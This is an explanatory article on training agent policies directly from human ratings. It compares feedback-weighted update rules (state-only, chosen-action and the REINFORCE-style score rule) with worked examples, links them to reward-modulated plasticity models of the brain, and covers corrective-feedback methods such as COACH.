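# Learning a policy directly from human ratings: what a feedback-weighted update can and cannot learn

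## What policies, ratings and feedback-weighted updates are

Learning a policy directly from human ratings is a way of training an agent, such as a robot or a chat program, in which a person watches the agent act and scores what it does. The training program immediately uses each score to change the agent's policy, the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The method is a form of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent improves by trial and error using a numerical signal. An engineer usually writes a formula for that signal in advance, but here the signal is the person's scores.

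A person can rate a behaviour without being able to perform it well. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) compares the rater to a sports coach, who often cannot perform at the athlete's level but can still give helpful comments. The survey treats ratings, which it calls "evaluative feedback", as one of five kinds of human guidance. The others include comparisons between two behaviours and demonstrations that leave out the actions.

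A person wants a small wheeled robot with a camera to drive up to a ball. When the robot turns towards the ball, the person presses a key worth +1, and when it turns away, a key worth −1. Each number is a rating, also called feedback, and is written f. A feedback-weighted update multiplies the rating by a vector (a list of numbers) built from a description of the situation, and adds the product to the adjustable numbers inside the policy. The update is meant to make the robot more likely to repeat an action in similar situations after a +1, and less likely after a −1. Whether that happens depends on the vector, and the simplest rules differ in whether they take the action into account.

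### States, features and the policy

A state, s, is the agent's situation at one moment, and an action, a, is what the agent does there. The policy receives the state only through its features, φ(s), a list of numbers that describe it. The robot's policy uses three features. The first is 1 when the ball is left of centre and 0 otherwise, the second rises from 0 to 1 as the ball gets nearer, and the third is always 1. The robot's actions are turn left, go forward and turn right.

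A common and simple policy keeps one weight for every pairing of a feature with an action. To find the preference for an action, it multiplies each feature by that action's weight and adds up the results. A function called the softmax then turns the preferences into probabilities:

π(a|s) = exp(θ_a · φ(s)) / Σ_b exp(θ_b · φ(s))

Here θ_a is the list of weights for action a, the dot stands for the multiplying and adding, and the sum runs over all actions b. The exponential makes every term positive, and the division makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the ball is far off to the left, so φ(s) = (1, 0, 1), and the weights for turning left are 0.9, 0 and 0.2, while all other weights are 0. Turning left then has preference 1.1, and the other two actions have preference 0. Since exp(1.1) is about 3 and exp(0) is 1, the robot turns left with probability 0.6 and takes each of the other actions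 with probability 0.2. The chance of taking other actions matters for learning because a rating concerns only what the agent did, so an agent that never varied its behaviour would get no ratings for anything else.

*Cobot* (Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, 2001) describes a working agent with a policy of roughly this kind. The agent, also called Cobot, took part in LambdaMOO, a text-based online world, and chose among nine social actions, such as starting a topic of conversation or introducing two users to each other. For each feature of the social scene, Cobot kept one weight per action. A positive weight made the action more probable when the feature was present. One feature was always 1, as in the robot example, and its weights captured what a user liked regardless of circumstances.

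The same terms apply to language models, which produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. *Policy Gradient Methods* (Van Roy, 2025) treats the text in the model's context window as the state and the next token as the action. The neural network's weights are the policy's parameters, θ, and one reply is a long sequence of actions.

### Returns, values and the advantage

Reinforcement learning usually models the agent's surroundings as a Markov decision process, which consists of sets of states and actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another (which depend only on the current state and action), a numerical reward for each move, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) keeps this model but replaces the fixed reward with numerical feedback from a trainer, who has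 a target policy in mind and tries to communicate it through that feedback.

The return is the sum of the rewards from a given moment onwards, each one shrunk by a further factor of γ for every step of delay:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

If the next three rewards are 1, 0 and 1 and nothing follows, the return is 1.81 with γ = 0.9 and 1.25 with γ = 0.5. With γ = 0 it is 1, because only the next reward counts. One can add up ratings in the same way, but much of the difficulty in using them is deciding whether one should.

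Chance affects both the agent's choices and the world's response, so the useful quantities are averages. The action value Q(s,a) is the expected return when the agent takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. The state value V(s) is the expected return when it follows the policy from the start, so V(s) is the average of the action values, weighted by the policy's own probabilities. The advantage is the difference:

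A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

It measures how much better an action is than the policy's average behaviour in that state. It follows in one line that the advantage averages to zero under the policy:

Σ_a π(a|s) A(s,a) = Σ_a π(a|s) Q(s,a) − V(s) Σ_a π(a|s) = V(s) − V(s) = 0

If the robot's three actions have values 2, 1 and 0, and its policy chooses them with probabilities 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the state value is 1.4. The advantages are 0.6, −0.4 and −1.4, and their probability-weighted sum is 0.36 − 0.08 − 0.28 = 0. Going forward has a positive action value, 1, but a negative advantage, −0.4. If the robot always turned right, the state value would be 0 and the advantage of going forward would be +1, so an action's advantage depends on the policy.

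### The policy gradient theorem and REINFORCE

Let J(θ) be the expected return of an agent that starts in a given state and follows the policy with parameters θ. The gradient ∇J(θ) lists how fast J changes as each parameter changes, so a small step along it improves the policy. Computing it looks hard, because a change in the parameters alters which actions the agent takes and, through them, which states it meets. Sutton, McAllester and colleagues, in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, proved in 1999 that the gradient contains no term for the change in the states:

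∇J(θ) = Σ_s d(s) Σ_a ∇π(a|s) Q(s,a)

The weight d(s) is the sum of the probabilities of being in state s at each step, with each probability discounted by γ for every step that has passed. According to the policy gradient theorem, the learner can improve the policy by shifting probability towards actions with high action values in the states the agent visits.

The proof unrolls the gradient of V(s) one step at a time. Since V(s) is the sum over actions of π(a|s)Q(s,a), its gradient has one part from the changing probabilities and another from the changing action values. The gradient of an action value is γ times the average gradient of V at the next state, which splits into the same two parts. Each repetition pushes the second part one step further into the future. In the end only parts of the first kind remain, one for every state the agent may reach, and d(s) is the total weight on the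 part for state s.

An agent in the middle of acting cannot work out these sums, since it does not know Q. It can sample. The identity ∇π = π ∇log π turns the sum over actions into an average over the actions the policy takes, and the return the agent goes on to receive can stand in for Q. The resulting update is REINFORCE:

Δθ = α G ∇log π(a|s)

The step size α is a small positive number. The vector ∇log π(a|s) points in the direction that makes the action just taken more probable, and the return settles how far to go and whether to go forwards or backwards. The logarithm also hides a division by π(a|s), which makes up for the fact that the agent tries its likelier actions more often. (An exact estimate of the discounted gradient also multiplies the update at step t by γ to the power t, to match d(s).)

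*Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (Williams, 1992) introduced the name REINFORCE, which abbreviates "REward Increment = Nonnegative Factor × Offset Reinforcement × Characteristic Eligibility". The factor is the step size, the characteristic eligibility is the derivative of the log-probability, and the offset is a baseline, a number subtracted from the reward to steady the learning. Williams worked mainly on tasks in which each reward depends only on the latest situation and action. For those tasks, he proved that the average update never points against the gradient of expected reward, and that it is proportional to the gradient when every weight has the same step size.

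REINFORCE is "unbiased" in the sense that its updates, averaged over everything that chance might have produced, equal the gradient times the step size. Any single update may be far off. Van Roy uses a problem with one state and two actions. The first action gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6 and the second with probability 0.4; otherwise the reward is 0. Suppose the policy has one parameter per action and picks each action half the time. Before scaling by α, an update changes the first action's parameter by +0.5 if the agent took that action and got the reward, by −0.5 if it took the other action and got the reward, and by 0 otherwise. These cases have probabilities 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, so the average change is +0.05, which equals the gradient for that parameter. But every nonzero update is ten times that size, and one update in five goes in the wrong direction. Van Roy's simulation,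 with a step size of 0.05, still ends with nearly all the probability on the better action.

That noise is a bigger problem when the feedback comes from a person. Sutton and colleagues noted that REINFORCE learns much more slowly than methods that also learn a value function. A simulation can make up the difference by running longer, but a person can't keep rating for long enough to do the same. Over five months, Cobot took 63,123 unprompted actions and received ratings for 3,171 of them, about one in twenty.

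REINFORCE's gradient estimate is unbiased only for on-policy data, meaning actions sampled from the policy being updated. It estimates the gradient of the expected total rating, so REINFORCE pushes the policy towards a higher total even if that total doesn't measure what people want.

### Credit over time and credit over features

In *Online Human Training of a Myoelectric Prosthesis Controller via Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning*, Pilarski, Dawson and colleagues describe credit assignment as the problem of deciding which earlier choices deserve the praise or blame for how things now stand. For example, the robot may make forty decisions while driving up to the ball, some of them bad, before the person presses +1 on its arrival. Williams's version of the update for whole episodes, where one number arrives at the end, adds up the log-probability gradients of all the steps and multiplies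 the sum by that number. A wrong turn in the middle therefore gets the same credit as the turns that corrected it. Wrong turns go with lower totals on average, so the updates can distinguish them from better turns over many episodes, but a handful of episodes may be too few.

Cobot had an easier version of the problem because it acted only once every few minutes on average. The algorithm assigned each rating to the most recent action and also passed it back to earlier ones. It still made mistakes, because Cobot also replied to users. Some users occasionally rated a reply, and the program assigned that rating to the last action Cobot had taken on its own initiative.

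Assigning credit to features is a separate problem that would remain even if every rating arrived instantly. Once the action to change has been identified, the update still has to divide the change among the weights. In Williams's rule for a unit that outputs either 1 or 0, each weight changes in proportion to its own input. An input of 0 leaves its weight unchanged, and larger inputs produce larger changes, whether or not they had anything to do with the reward.

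In the earlier example, the robot turns left when the ball is on its left, and the person presses +1. With a step size of 0.1, REINFORCE adds 0.04 to the weight that joins "ball on the left" to turning left, as the person intended. It also adds 0.04 to the weight on the feature that is always 1, so the robot is now slightly more likely to turn left wherever the ball is. The person rated only one turn, and the +1 contains no information about which feature justified it. Only ratings in other situations can separate the two, for instance a −1 for turning left when the ball is on the right.

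A designer can limit the spillover by choosing features that are active in few states. Pilarski and colleagues described the state of a simulated arm with 4,636,426 binary features, of which exactly 101 were active at any moment, so one moment's experience changed very few weights. With such features, the agent needs experience in more states, because what it learns in one state carries over only to states that share active features with it.

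### How human raters came to supply the numbers

Researchers developed the mathematics before they applied it to human ratings. Barto, Sutton and Anderson (1983), in *Neuronlike adaptive elements that can solve difficult learning control problems*, trained a controller to balance a pole on a moving cart using only a failure signal. An actor adjusted the control rule, while a critic learned to predict how things would go and used its predictions to give the actor feedback at every moment. Sutton's 1984 doctoral thesis studied such actor-critic rules systematically. Williams circulated early versions of his results from 1986 and published the REINFORCE article in 1992. All of this work took the reward from the task. Cobot began to take rewards from people on 10 May 2000, when its designers let any LambdaMOO user reward or punish it, and 254 of them did. In June 2011 Pilarski and colleagues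 reported an actor-critic controller for a simulated prosthetic arm, which a person trained in under ten minutes of interaction with key presses worth +0.5 or −0.5. Both systems used human ratings in algorithms designed for machine-made rewards. Researchers also developed algorithms around the way people rate, including TAMER, which learns a model of the person's ratings, and in 2017 COACH, which applies each rating directly to the policy. The best-known use of human judgement today, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is indirect. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes how developers first train a reward model on people's preferences, then use that model to score the language model's outputs.

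The direct route needs only one substitution. MacGlashan and colleagues put the rating f where REINFORCE has the return:

Δθ = α f ∇log π(a|s)

They showed that the guarantee still holds when, on average, the rating equals the action value or differs from it by an amount that does not depend on the action. The advantage meets that condition. But a person rating a robot is not estimating a discounted sum of future rewards. A +1 may mean that the last move was correct, that it was better than the robot's usual effort, or that the robot has finally reached the ball.

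Ratings can behave very differently from an ordinary reward, as they did with Cobot. The user who trained it most, with 594 rated actions, clearly liked one word game, and Cobot learned to choose that game for this user with probability 0.99. Two of its nine actions started the game, so an agent choosing at random would pick it with probability of about 0.22. Yet as Cobot's behaviour came to match what people had asked for, the average reward per step fell, both for this user and across all users, which would be a sign of failure in a standard experiment. Isbell and colleagues attributed the fall to tastes that drifted and to satisfied users who saw no need to keep rewarding what Cobot already did.

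## Writing the update: ratings, features and the action taken

The three simplest feedback-weighted updates differ only in the vector that multiplies the rating. The state-only rule uses the features of the situation and ignores what the agent did. The chosen-action rule uses the same features but changes only the weights of the action taken. The score rule uses the gradient of the log-probability of the action taken, as REINFORCE does. All three raise some weights after praise and lower them after blame, but on average they can move the same policy in opposite directions.

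Take a softmax policy with one list of weights per action. The agent takes action a in state s and receives the rating f. Each rule then changes the weights of every action b as follows:

State-only rule: Δθ_b = α f φ(s)

Chosen-action rule: Δθ_b = α f 1[b = a] φ(s)

Score rule: Δθ_b = α f (1[b = a] − π(b|s)) φ(s)

The symbol 1[b = a] is 1 when b is the action taken and 0 otherwise. The score rule's formula comes from the logarithm of the softmax:

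log π(a|s) = θ_a · φ(s) − log Σ_c exp(θ_c · φ(s))

The first term contains only the weights of the action taken, and its gradient with respect to them is φ(s). The second term contains every action's weights, and its gradient with respect to θ_b is π(b|s) φ(s). Subtracting the second gradient from the first gives the bracket in the score rule. If a programmer lets software compute the gradient, multiplying the rating by the action's preference gives the chosen-action rule, while multiplying it by the action's log-probability gives the score rule.

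### Features without the action

The state-only rule never changes a softmax policy, even though the weights grow after praise. It adds the same vector to every action's weights, so in any given state every action's preference changes by the same amount c. Since exp(h + c) = exp(c) exp(h), the factor exp(c) appears in the numerator of the softmax and in every term of the denominator, and it cancels. This happens in every state, including states the agent has not met.

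With a single continuous output, nothing cancels the shift. Suppose the robot's turning speed is u = θ · φ(s), negative for left and positive for right. One rating changes the output in the same state by α f times the sum of the squared features, so the output rises wherever ratings average above zero. Let this change be 0.1 for a rating of +1. The ball is on the left, the robot correctly turns at −0.3, and the person presses +1. The output becomes −0.2. After two more presses it is 0 and the robot stops turning, and a fourth press turns it away from the ball. A rating of −1 for turning too sharply to the left would make the robot turn left even more sharply.

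A two-action policy with only one list of weights has the same fault. If θ · φ(s) sets the probability of braking, praise for correctly not braking makes braking more likely.

### One example, two opposite results

The chosen-action rule does use the action, but its error is harder to see. Suppose the ball is straight ahead and the robot can either creep or drive towards it. At first, it creeps with probability 0.8 and drives with probability 0.2. The person likes both but prefers driving, and gives 1 for creeping and 2 for driving. The only feature is always 1, so each action has a single weight, which is also its preference. The policy depends only on the gap between the two preferences, creeping minus driving, which starts at log 4, about 1.39.

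Under the chosen-action rule, a creep changes the gap by +1 and a drive changes it by −2, in units of the step size. Creeping happens four times as often, so the average change is

0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = +0.4

The update moves the policy towards the worse action, although the person gave the better action twice the rating.

Under the score rule, a creep adds 1 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.2 to creeping's preference and takes 0.2 from driving's, so the gap grows by 0.4. A drive adds 2 × (1 − 0.2) = 1.6 to driving's preference and takes 1.6 from creeping's, so the gap shrinks by 3.2. The average change is

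0.8 × 0.4 − 0.2 × 3.2 = −0.32

The bracketed term in the score rule makes updates small for frequent actions and large for rare ones, so REINFORCE already corrects for how often each action is taken.

The same calculation works for any number of actions. Let f(a) be the average rating of action a in state s, and let f̄ be the average over the policy's own choices, f̄ = Σ_a π(a|s) f(a). The expected changes are

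State-only rule: α f̄ φ(s), the same for every action

Chosen-action rule: α π(b|s) f(b) φ(s)

Score rule: α π(b|s) (f(b) − f̄) φ(s)

The score rule raises the weights of actions that the person rates above the policy's current average and lowers the others. The chosen-action rule compares actions by π(b|s) f(b), the probability that the policy chooses action b in state s multiplied by the person's rating of b.

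In the example, let p be the probability of creeping. The chosen-action rule changes the gap by p − 2(1 − p) = 3p − 2 on average. When p is above 2/3, this change is positive, so the rule favours creeping, the worse action, and the push gets stronger as p rises. When p is below 2/3, the rule favours driving, and the push gets stronger as p falls. The outcome therefore depends on the starting probabilities. A test that begins with equal probabilities will look fine on average, and the fault will show only when someone trains a policy that already strongly favours creeping.

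For two positive ratings, the threshold is the better rating divided by the sum of the two, which approaches one half as the ratings get closer together. With ratings of 4 and 5 on a five-star scale it is 5/9, about 0.56, so a slight existing preference for the worse action is enough to make the average update strengthen it. Random sampling can also push a policy that starts below the threshold over it.

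Negative ratings produce a different failure. If the person gives −2 for creeping and −1 for driving, the chosen-action rule changes the gap by 1 − 3p on average. This change is zero at p = 1/3, and the policy returns to that point from either side, so the robot keeps creeping one time in three for as long as the ratings continue. Under the score rule, the average change in the gap is 2p(1 − p) times the difference between the two ratings, so its sign is right for every p. But at p = 0.99 the change is only about −0.02, so a robot that has almost stopped driving will be slow to start again.

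### The covariance identity and the baseline

One identity explains all these results. Call the quantity that the rule multiplies by the rating the activity, x. The average of a product is the covariance plus the product of the averages:

E[f x] = Cov(f, x) + E[f] E[x]

The covariance is the average of (f − E[f])(x − E[x]), and multiplying out the brackets in this average proves the identity. The covariance measures whether high ratings go together with high activity, which is the information a learner needs. The second term would be there even if the person gave every action the same rating.

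For the chosen-action rule, x is 1 when the agent takes the action and 0 otherwise, so its average is the action's probability. The mean rating in the example is 1.2. Creeping's average update of 0.8 is the sum of a covariance of −0.16 and a product of averages of 0.96. Driving's average update of 0.4 is the sum of 0.16 and 0.24. The covariances correctly make driving's update larger by 0.32, but the products of averages make creeping's larger by 0.72, so creeping gets the larger update overall.

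The score rule subtracts π(b|s) from the activity. Within one state this is a constant shift, so it does not change the covariance, but it makes the average activity zero, and only the covariance of −0.32 remains. For the state-only rule, x is the same whatever the agent does, so within one state its covariance with the rating is zero and the whole update is the unwanted term.

It follows that subtracting a baseline b from every rating cannot change the score rule's expected update. The proof holds for any policy that gives every action a positive probability, whether it is a softmax of features or a large neural network. The baseline changes the expected update by −α b times the average of ∇log π(a|s), and that average is

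Σ_a π(a|s) ∇log π(a|s) = Σ_a ∇π(a|s) = ∇ Σ_a π(a|s) = ∇1 = 0

The first step uses the identity ∇π = π ∇log π, and the last uses the fact that probabilities add up to 1. Van Roy writes out the proof for a baseline that may depend on the current parameters and on everything that happened earlier. The baseline must not depend on the action just sampled, because if it did, b could not be taken outside the sum. A rater's leniency therefore changes what the policy will learn if it differs between actions, but not if it is the same for all of them.

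The table shows the average change in the gap when the person shifts both ratings by the same amount. Positive numbers favour creeping, the worse action.

| Ratings for creeping and driving | Chosen-action rule | Score rule |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | +1.00 | −0.32 |
| 1 and 2 | +0.40 | −0.32 |
| 0 and 1 | −0.20 | −0.32 |
| −0.2 and 0.8 | −0.32 | −0.32 |
| −2 and −1 | −1.40 | −0.32 |

The two rules agree in the fourth row, where the average rating is 0.8 × (−0.2) + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0. They agree whenever the average is zero, since E[f] = 0 removes the second term of the identity whatever the activity is. The average has to be zero in each state separately, under the current policy. As the policy improves, the average rating rises, so a fixed offset that was right at the start will not stay right.

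Many tasks don't need exact agreement. With two actions, the chosen-action rule moves in the right direction at every p as long as the better action has a positive rating and the worse one a negative rating. That may be why the rule so often gives good results when the ratings come from keys worth +1 and −1. The problem returns when two actions in the same state both get positive ratings but one deserves a higher rating.

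MacGlashan and colleagues changed their robot's action preferences directly because, they said, this taught it more quickly which action goes with which sight. Their convergence argument, however, concerns the score rule. The two rules have the same expected update if the trainer's ratings are true advantages, which average zero under the policy. Older actor-critic programs could use the chosen-action form for a similar reason. They use the critic's error in place of the rating, and this error averages zero in each state once the critic's values are accurate. Ratings from a human trainer with buttons for +1, +4 and −1 need not average zero, though this trainer did give less praise as each behaviour improved, which brings the average closer to zero.

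### The same split in models of the brain

Neuroscientists came to the same identity by asking how connections between neurons could learn from reward. In Hebbian learning, the classical account, a connection changes according to the joint activity of the sending and receiving neurons. In spike-timing-dependent plasticity (STDP), a version of Hebbian learning, the change depends on precise timing. Usually, the connection strengthens when the sender fires just before the receiver and weakens when the order is reversed. Reward-modulated STDP (R-STDP) multiplies this change by a reward signal shared by all connections. The sender's activity corresponds to a feature, the receiver's spike to the action taken, and the reward to the rating, so R-STDP has the form of the chosen-action rule.

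A rival rule, R-max, comes from applying the policy gradient to a neuron that fires at random with a probability set by its inputs. It replaces the spike with the spike minus the expected firing rate, which is the bracketed term in the score rule written in different notation.

Frémaux, Sprekeler and Gerstner (2010), in *Functional Requirements for Reward-Modulated Spike-Timing-Dependent Plasticity*, applied the identity to a broad class of such rules. They called the product of averages an "unsupervised" bias, because it changes the connections regardless of which behaviour earned the reward. They measured its effect in simulations where five output neurons with 50 shared inputs had to reproduce one-second target spike patterns, and the five received a single shared score at the end of each trial. The learning signal was the reward minus its running average, plus a constant that they varied.

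R-STDP learned the task when the constant was zero. A constant of about a quarter of the reward's standard deviation stopped it from learning, and with a constant of about −0.4 standard deviations it ended below its starting performance. Its errors matched those of plain STDP without reward, with neurons firing too early when the constant was positive and too late when it was negative. R-max lost performance gradually with the same constants. Frémaux and colleagues then cut the learning rate to about a sixteenth and extended training from 5,000 trials to 80,000. This removed most of R-max's loss, which shows that noise had caused it. It barely helped R-STDP, whose average update pointed in the wrong direction.

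In a second experiment the network had to learn two patterns in random order, and a single running average was no longer enough for R-STDP. The average lay between the two patterns' own averages, so the signal was too high for one pattern and too low for the other. In one run the network improved for about 4,000 trials, until the rewards for the two patterns became slightly different. Performance then dropped to its starting level and did not recover. With a separate average for each pattern, R-STDP learned at least 32 patterns at once. In a related movement-learning task, presenting one pattern at a time in blocks of 500 trials worked as well as keeping separate averages. Likewise, when a person trains a robot with ratings, subtracting one overall average does not repair the chosen-action rule if some situations regularly earn higher ratings than others.

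An imperfect average need not have such severe consequences. Loewenstein (2008), in *Robustness of Learning That Is Based on Covariance-Driven Synaptic Plasticity*, studied a model that chooses between two options. When he subtracted only 90 per cent of the mean, the simulated connection strengths grew steadily without limit. Once he limited that growth, small errors in the subtraction had only a small effect on the choices. This is because the neurons for both options are active on every trial in this model, so the unwanted drift is the same for both connections. The drift resembles the state-only shift and makes the two options more nearly equal. Under the chosen-action rule, by contrast, the drift is larger for the action the agent already prefers, so it reinforces itself.

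The extra term can be useful in a model. Frémaux and Gerstner (2016), in *Neuromodulated Spike-Timing-Dependent Plasticity, and Theory of Three-Factor Learning Rules*, describe a model by Izhikevich in which the average Hebbian change is slightly negative and all rewards are positive. The product of the average change and the average reward slowly weakens every connection, while the one connection whose activity brings the reward grows stronger. Kerr, Grayden and colleagues (2014), in *Coexistence of Reward and Unsupervised Learning*, argue that brains may need this kind of learning, since much of their input comes without reward. A policy meant to follow a person's ratings does not need it, so the term is an error there.

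### Why a correction can use the features alone

The score rule also exists for a continuous output, and it needs random variation to work. Let the program add a random number z to the output before the robot acts, so that u = θ · φ(s) + z, where z follows a normal distribution with mean zero and variance σ². The gradient of the log-probability is then z φ(s)/σ², and the update is

Δθ = α f z φ(s)/σ²

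If the robot turns further left than usual and the person approves, the usual output moves left. On average, the coefficient of α φ(s) is the covariance of f and z divided by the variance of z, which is the slope of the best-fit line of rating against the outputs tried in that state. If z is always zero, the program cannot measure a slope and learns nothing.

Burms, Caluwaerts and Dambre (2015), in *Reward-Modulated Hebbian Plasticity as Leverage for Partially Embodied Control in Compliant Robotics*, start from a rule of this kind, reward times noise times features, for neural networks and a simulated robot made of rods and springs. They warn that any significant bias in the reward spoils the results, so they subtract a predicted reward. Because the noise z averages zero, a constant bias does not change the average update, but it makes individual updates noisier.

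A rating leaves the program to find the direction by trial and error. A person who presses "more to the left" supplies the direction. Celemin and Ruiz-del-Solar built a method on such presses and called it COACH, for "COrrective Advice Communicated by Humans". It shares only its acronym with the algorithm of MacGlashan and colleagues. In *An Interactive Framework for Learning Continuous Actions Policies Based on Corrective Feedback*, the person signals that the current action should be larger or smaller. Write h for the signal, +1 or −1, and e for a fixed size of correction. The update is

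Δθ = α h e φ(s)

This is the state-only rule with h e in place of the rating. It is sound here because the press can be treated as a label for supervised learning, in which a program is given the right answer. The label is the robot's output moved by e in the direction given, y = u + h e. Ordinary regression reduces the squared error ½(y − θ · φ(s))², and a small step down its gradient changes the weights by α (y − θ · φ(s)) φ(s). The robot acted without added noise, so u = θ · φ(s) and the bracket equals h e. The features are therefore multiplied by a signed error, which gives the direction in which the output should change.

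In the earlier example, the robot correctly turned left at −0.3, but praise undid the turn. With corrections, a satisfied person presses nothing and the output stays at −0.3. If the person wants −0.5, they press h = −1 until the output gets there, and +1 if it overshoots. The average update is zero where the person is satisfied, whereas praise under the state-only rule moves the output away from that point.

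The fixed size e is the weak part, because a press doesn't show how far the action should move. Celemin and Ruiz-del-Solar's program instead learns to predict the person's next correction from the state, and sets the step size to the magnitude of that prediction plus a small constant. Steps are large where the person has kept pressing the same way, because the prediction is close to +1 or −1, and small where presses have alternated, because it is close to zero.

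Deep COACH, or D-COACH, applies the idea to neural networks. In *Interactive Learning with Corrective Feedback for Policies based on Deep Neural Networks*, Pérez-Dattari, Celemin and colleagues (2018) dropped the model that predicts corrections and kept a buffer of past ones. After each key press, the program trains the network on the new state and label, and then on a batch from the buffer. It also trains on further batches at regular intervals. When an action has several dimensions, each dimension gets its own signal, and one key can send several signals. In a simulated car race, the "forward" key raised the acceleration and lowered the brake.

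To test the buffer under controlled conditions, the researchers replaced the person with a well-trained policy that signalled the sign of the difference between its own action and the learner's. A learner with the buffer and advice that was wrong 20 per cent of the time did better than one with perfect advice and no buffer. Ten people, each with about five minutes' practice, also taught a simulated pole-balancing task. They were less effective than the error-free simulated teacher, but their learners improved far faster than DDPG, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that used the task's reward. In the car race, a policy trained by an experienced teacher for about 75 minutes averaged 903 points over 20 evaluations, where 900 counts as solving the task. The program used that score only to measure performance, not to train the policy.

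The buffer also creates a problem, because each stored label is only one step better than the action the robot took at the time. Suppose the output was 0.2, the person wanted 0.5, and a press for "more" with e = 0.1 stored the label 0.3. Once the output has reached 0.45, training on that label pulls it back towards 0.3, away from what the person wanted. In *From Action Labels to Sets*, Li, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues (2026) identify this as a central limitation of COACH-style methods, which often have to discard all but recent corrections. Their method, CLIC, stores each correction as a set of acceptable actions in the indicated direction, with no exact target. In the example, the right output is still above 0.2 when the robot reaches 0.45, so the old correction remains valid. In their simulations and robot experiments, CLIC matched the best existing methods when the data were accurate and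 was substantially more robust when the feedback was noisy or gave only a direction.

Corrections of "more" or "less" suit actions that vary in amount, but they don't apply to Cobot's choice between starting a topic and introducing two users. The nearest equivalent there is for the person to name the action the agent should have taken, a*. The supervised update for a softmax policy is then α (1[b = a*] − π(b|s)) φ(s), which is the score rule with a rating of 1 and a* in place of the sampled action. Both kinds of advice require the person to know what would have been better, which a rating does not.

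### Checking an update

A programmer can tell the rules apart without running an experiment. They pick one state, give the policy at least three actions with unequal probabilities, and assign each action a rating. For each action, they compute the update that the real code would make from the same starting weights and multiply it by the action's probability. The sum of these products is the expected update, with no sampling error. They then add 10 to every rating and repeat the calculation. If the differences between the actions' preferences change by the same amounts both times, the update does not depend on where the rater puts zero.

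The score rule passes this test. The chosen-action rule fails badly, since the average change in the gap goes from +0.4 to +6.4 in the creeping and driving example. The state-only rule also passes when the policy is a softmax, but only because it never changes the policy. A second test catches this by raising the rating of one action alone. The expected update should then give that action a higher probability than it would with the original ratings.

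The third action exposes a common bug, in which the program multiplies the chosen action's update by 1 − π(a|s) but doesn't update the other actions' weights. With two actions, this version passes the test because p(1 − p) is the same for both. With three actions that have probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and a rating of 1 for everything, the preferences rise by 0.24, 0.16 and 0.16 on average. The policy then drifts towards its most likely action even though the person has expressed no preference.

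For a continuous output with added noise, the programmer can evaluate the update at pairs of noise values, +z and −z, so that a constant added to the ratings cancels exactly. Averages from the log of a real run are a poor substitute because, under the score rule, the constant changes every update and disappears only in the average over many. Corrections should fail the test, because a correction of zero always means leaving the output where it is.

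## Deciding what a rating stands for

The rater's choice of zero does not affect the score rule, but what the agent learns still depends on what the person was rating. The score rule is easiest to analyse with no memory, where each rating changes only the action it was given for.

Let f(s,a) be the average rating of action a in state s, and let F(s) = Σ_a π(a|s) f(s,a) be the average rating that the policy earns there. In state s, the expected update is

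α Σ_a π(a|s) f(s,a) ∇log π(a|s) = α Σ_a f(s,a) ∇π(a|s) = α ∇F(s)

where the gradient treats the ratings as fixed numbers. The rule therefore climbs the average rating state by state. If a softmax policy has separate preferences for each state, one small step raises F(s) by about α Σ_b π(b|s)² (f(s,b) − F(s))². This is never negative, and it is zero only when the person rates all the actions equally.

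The update has no term for the states an action leads to, so the agent never learns to take an action that gets a low rating now but leads to better ones later. When states share weights, the update moves the policy toward a higher average of F(s), weighted by how often the agent visits each state. It may therefore lower the average rating in a rare state to raise it in a common one.

### Five meanings of the same number

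Suppose the ball is behind a low table. The robot can drive straight at it or take a detour. Driving straight earns +1 for getting closer, but then the robot gets stuck and earns nothing more. The detour earns −1 at first, because the robot moves away from the ball, and then +1 on each of four further steps. Without discounting, driving straight has value 1 and the detour has value 3. The robot currently drives straight with probability 0.9, so the state value is 1.2.

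The table shows the ratings a person would give under five readings of the task. The gap is the preference for driving straight minus the preference for the detour, so a negative change favours the detour. Under the score rule, the gap changes on average by 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18 times the difference between the two ratings, in units of the step size.

| What the rating means | Straight | Detour | Average change in the gap | What the rule learns |
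|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate reward | +1 | −1 | +0.36 | Short-sighted behaviour: the action with the best next reward |
| Agreement with a target policy | −1 | +1 | −0.36 | The target policy |
| Advantage over current behaviour | −0.2 | +1.8 | −0.36 | Higher expected return, by following the true policy gradient |
| Shortfall from the best action | −2 | 0 | −0.36 | The best policy, if each state has its own weights |
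| General approval of how things are going | +1 | +1 | 0 | Nothing on average, only noise |

In the first row, the robot learns to get stuck even though the update works as designed. The detour's value depends on later rewards, and a rule with no memory never connects those rewards to the detour. In the third row, the person has already looked ahead and put the forecast into one number, so the rule needs no memory. The update follows the true gradient because that number is an advantage, which is the action value minus a baseline.

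If the ratings are advantages, a run's average rating doesn't show whether the policy improved. Advantages average to zero under a bad policy as well as a good one, so the average would stay at zero even as the robot went from getting stuck to reaching the ball. Cobot's falling reward is easier to understand if its users were rating it this way.

The shortfall is Q*(s,a) − V*(s), where the star marks values under the best possible policy. It is zero for the best action and negative for any worse one. It equals the average of r + γV*(s′) − V*(s), where r is the next reward and s′ the next state. If each rating equals this shortfall, the expected discounted sum of ratings over an episode is the agent's expected return minus the best possible return, because the intermediate V* terms cancel.

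Shortfall and advantage give the same average update in the example because the robot steers well after the detour. If it got lost there and ended with a total of −1, training on the advantage would push it towards driving straight until its steering improved, while training on the shortfall would push it towards the detour from the start. The shortfall still leads to the best policy eventually if each state has separate weights, but it may not if states share weights, because the update does not account for how changing the policy changes which states the agent visits.

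In the last row, a +1 for driving straight widens the gap by 0.2 and a +1 for the detour narrows it by 1.8. These changes cancel on average because the robot drives straight nine times as often as it takes the detour, but every update still moves the policy.

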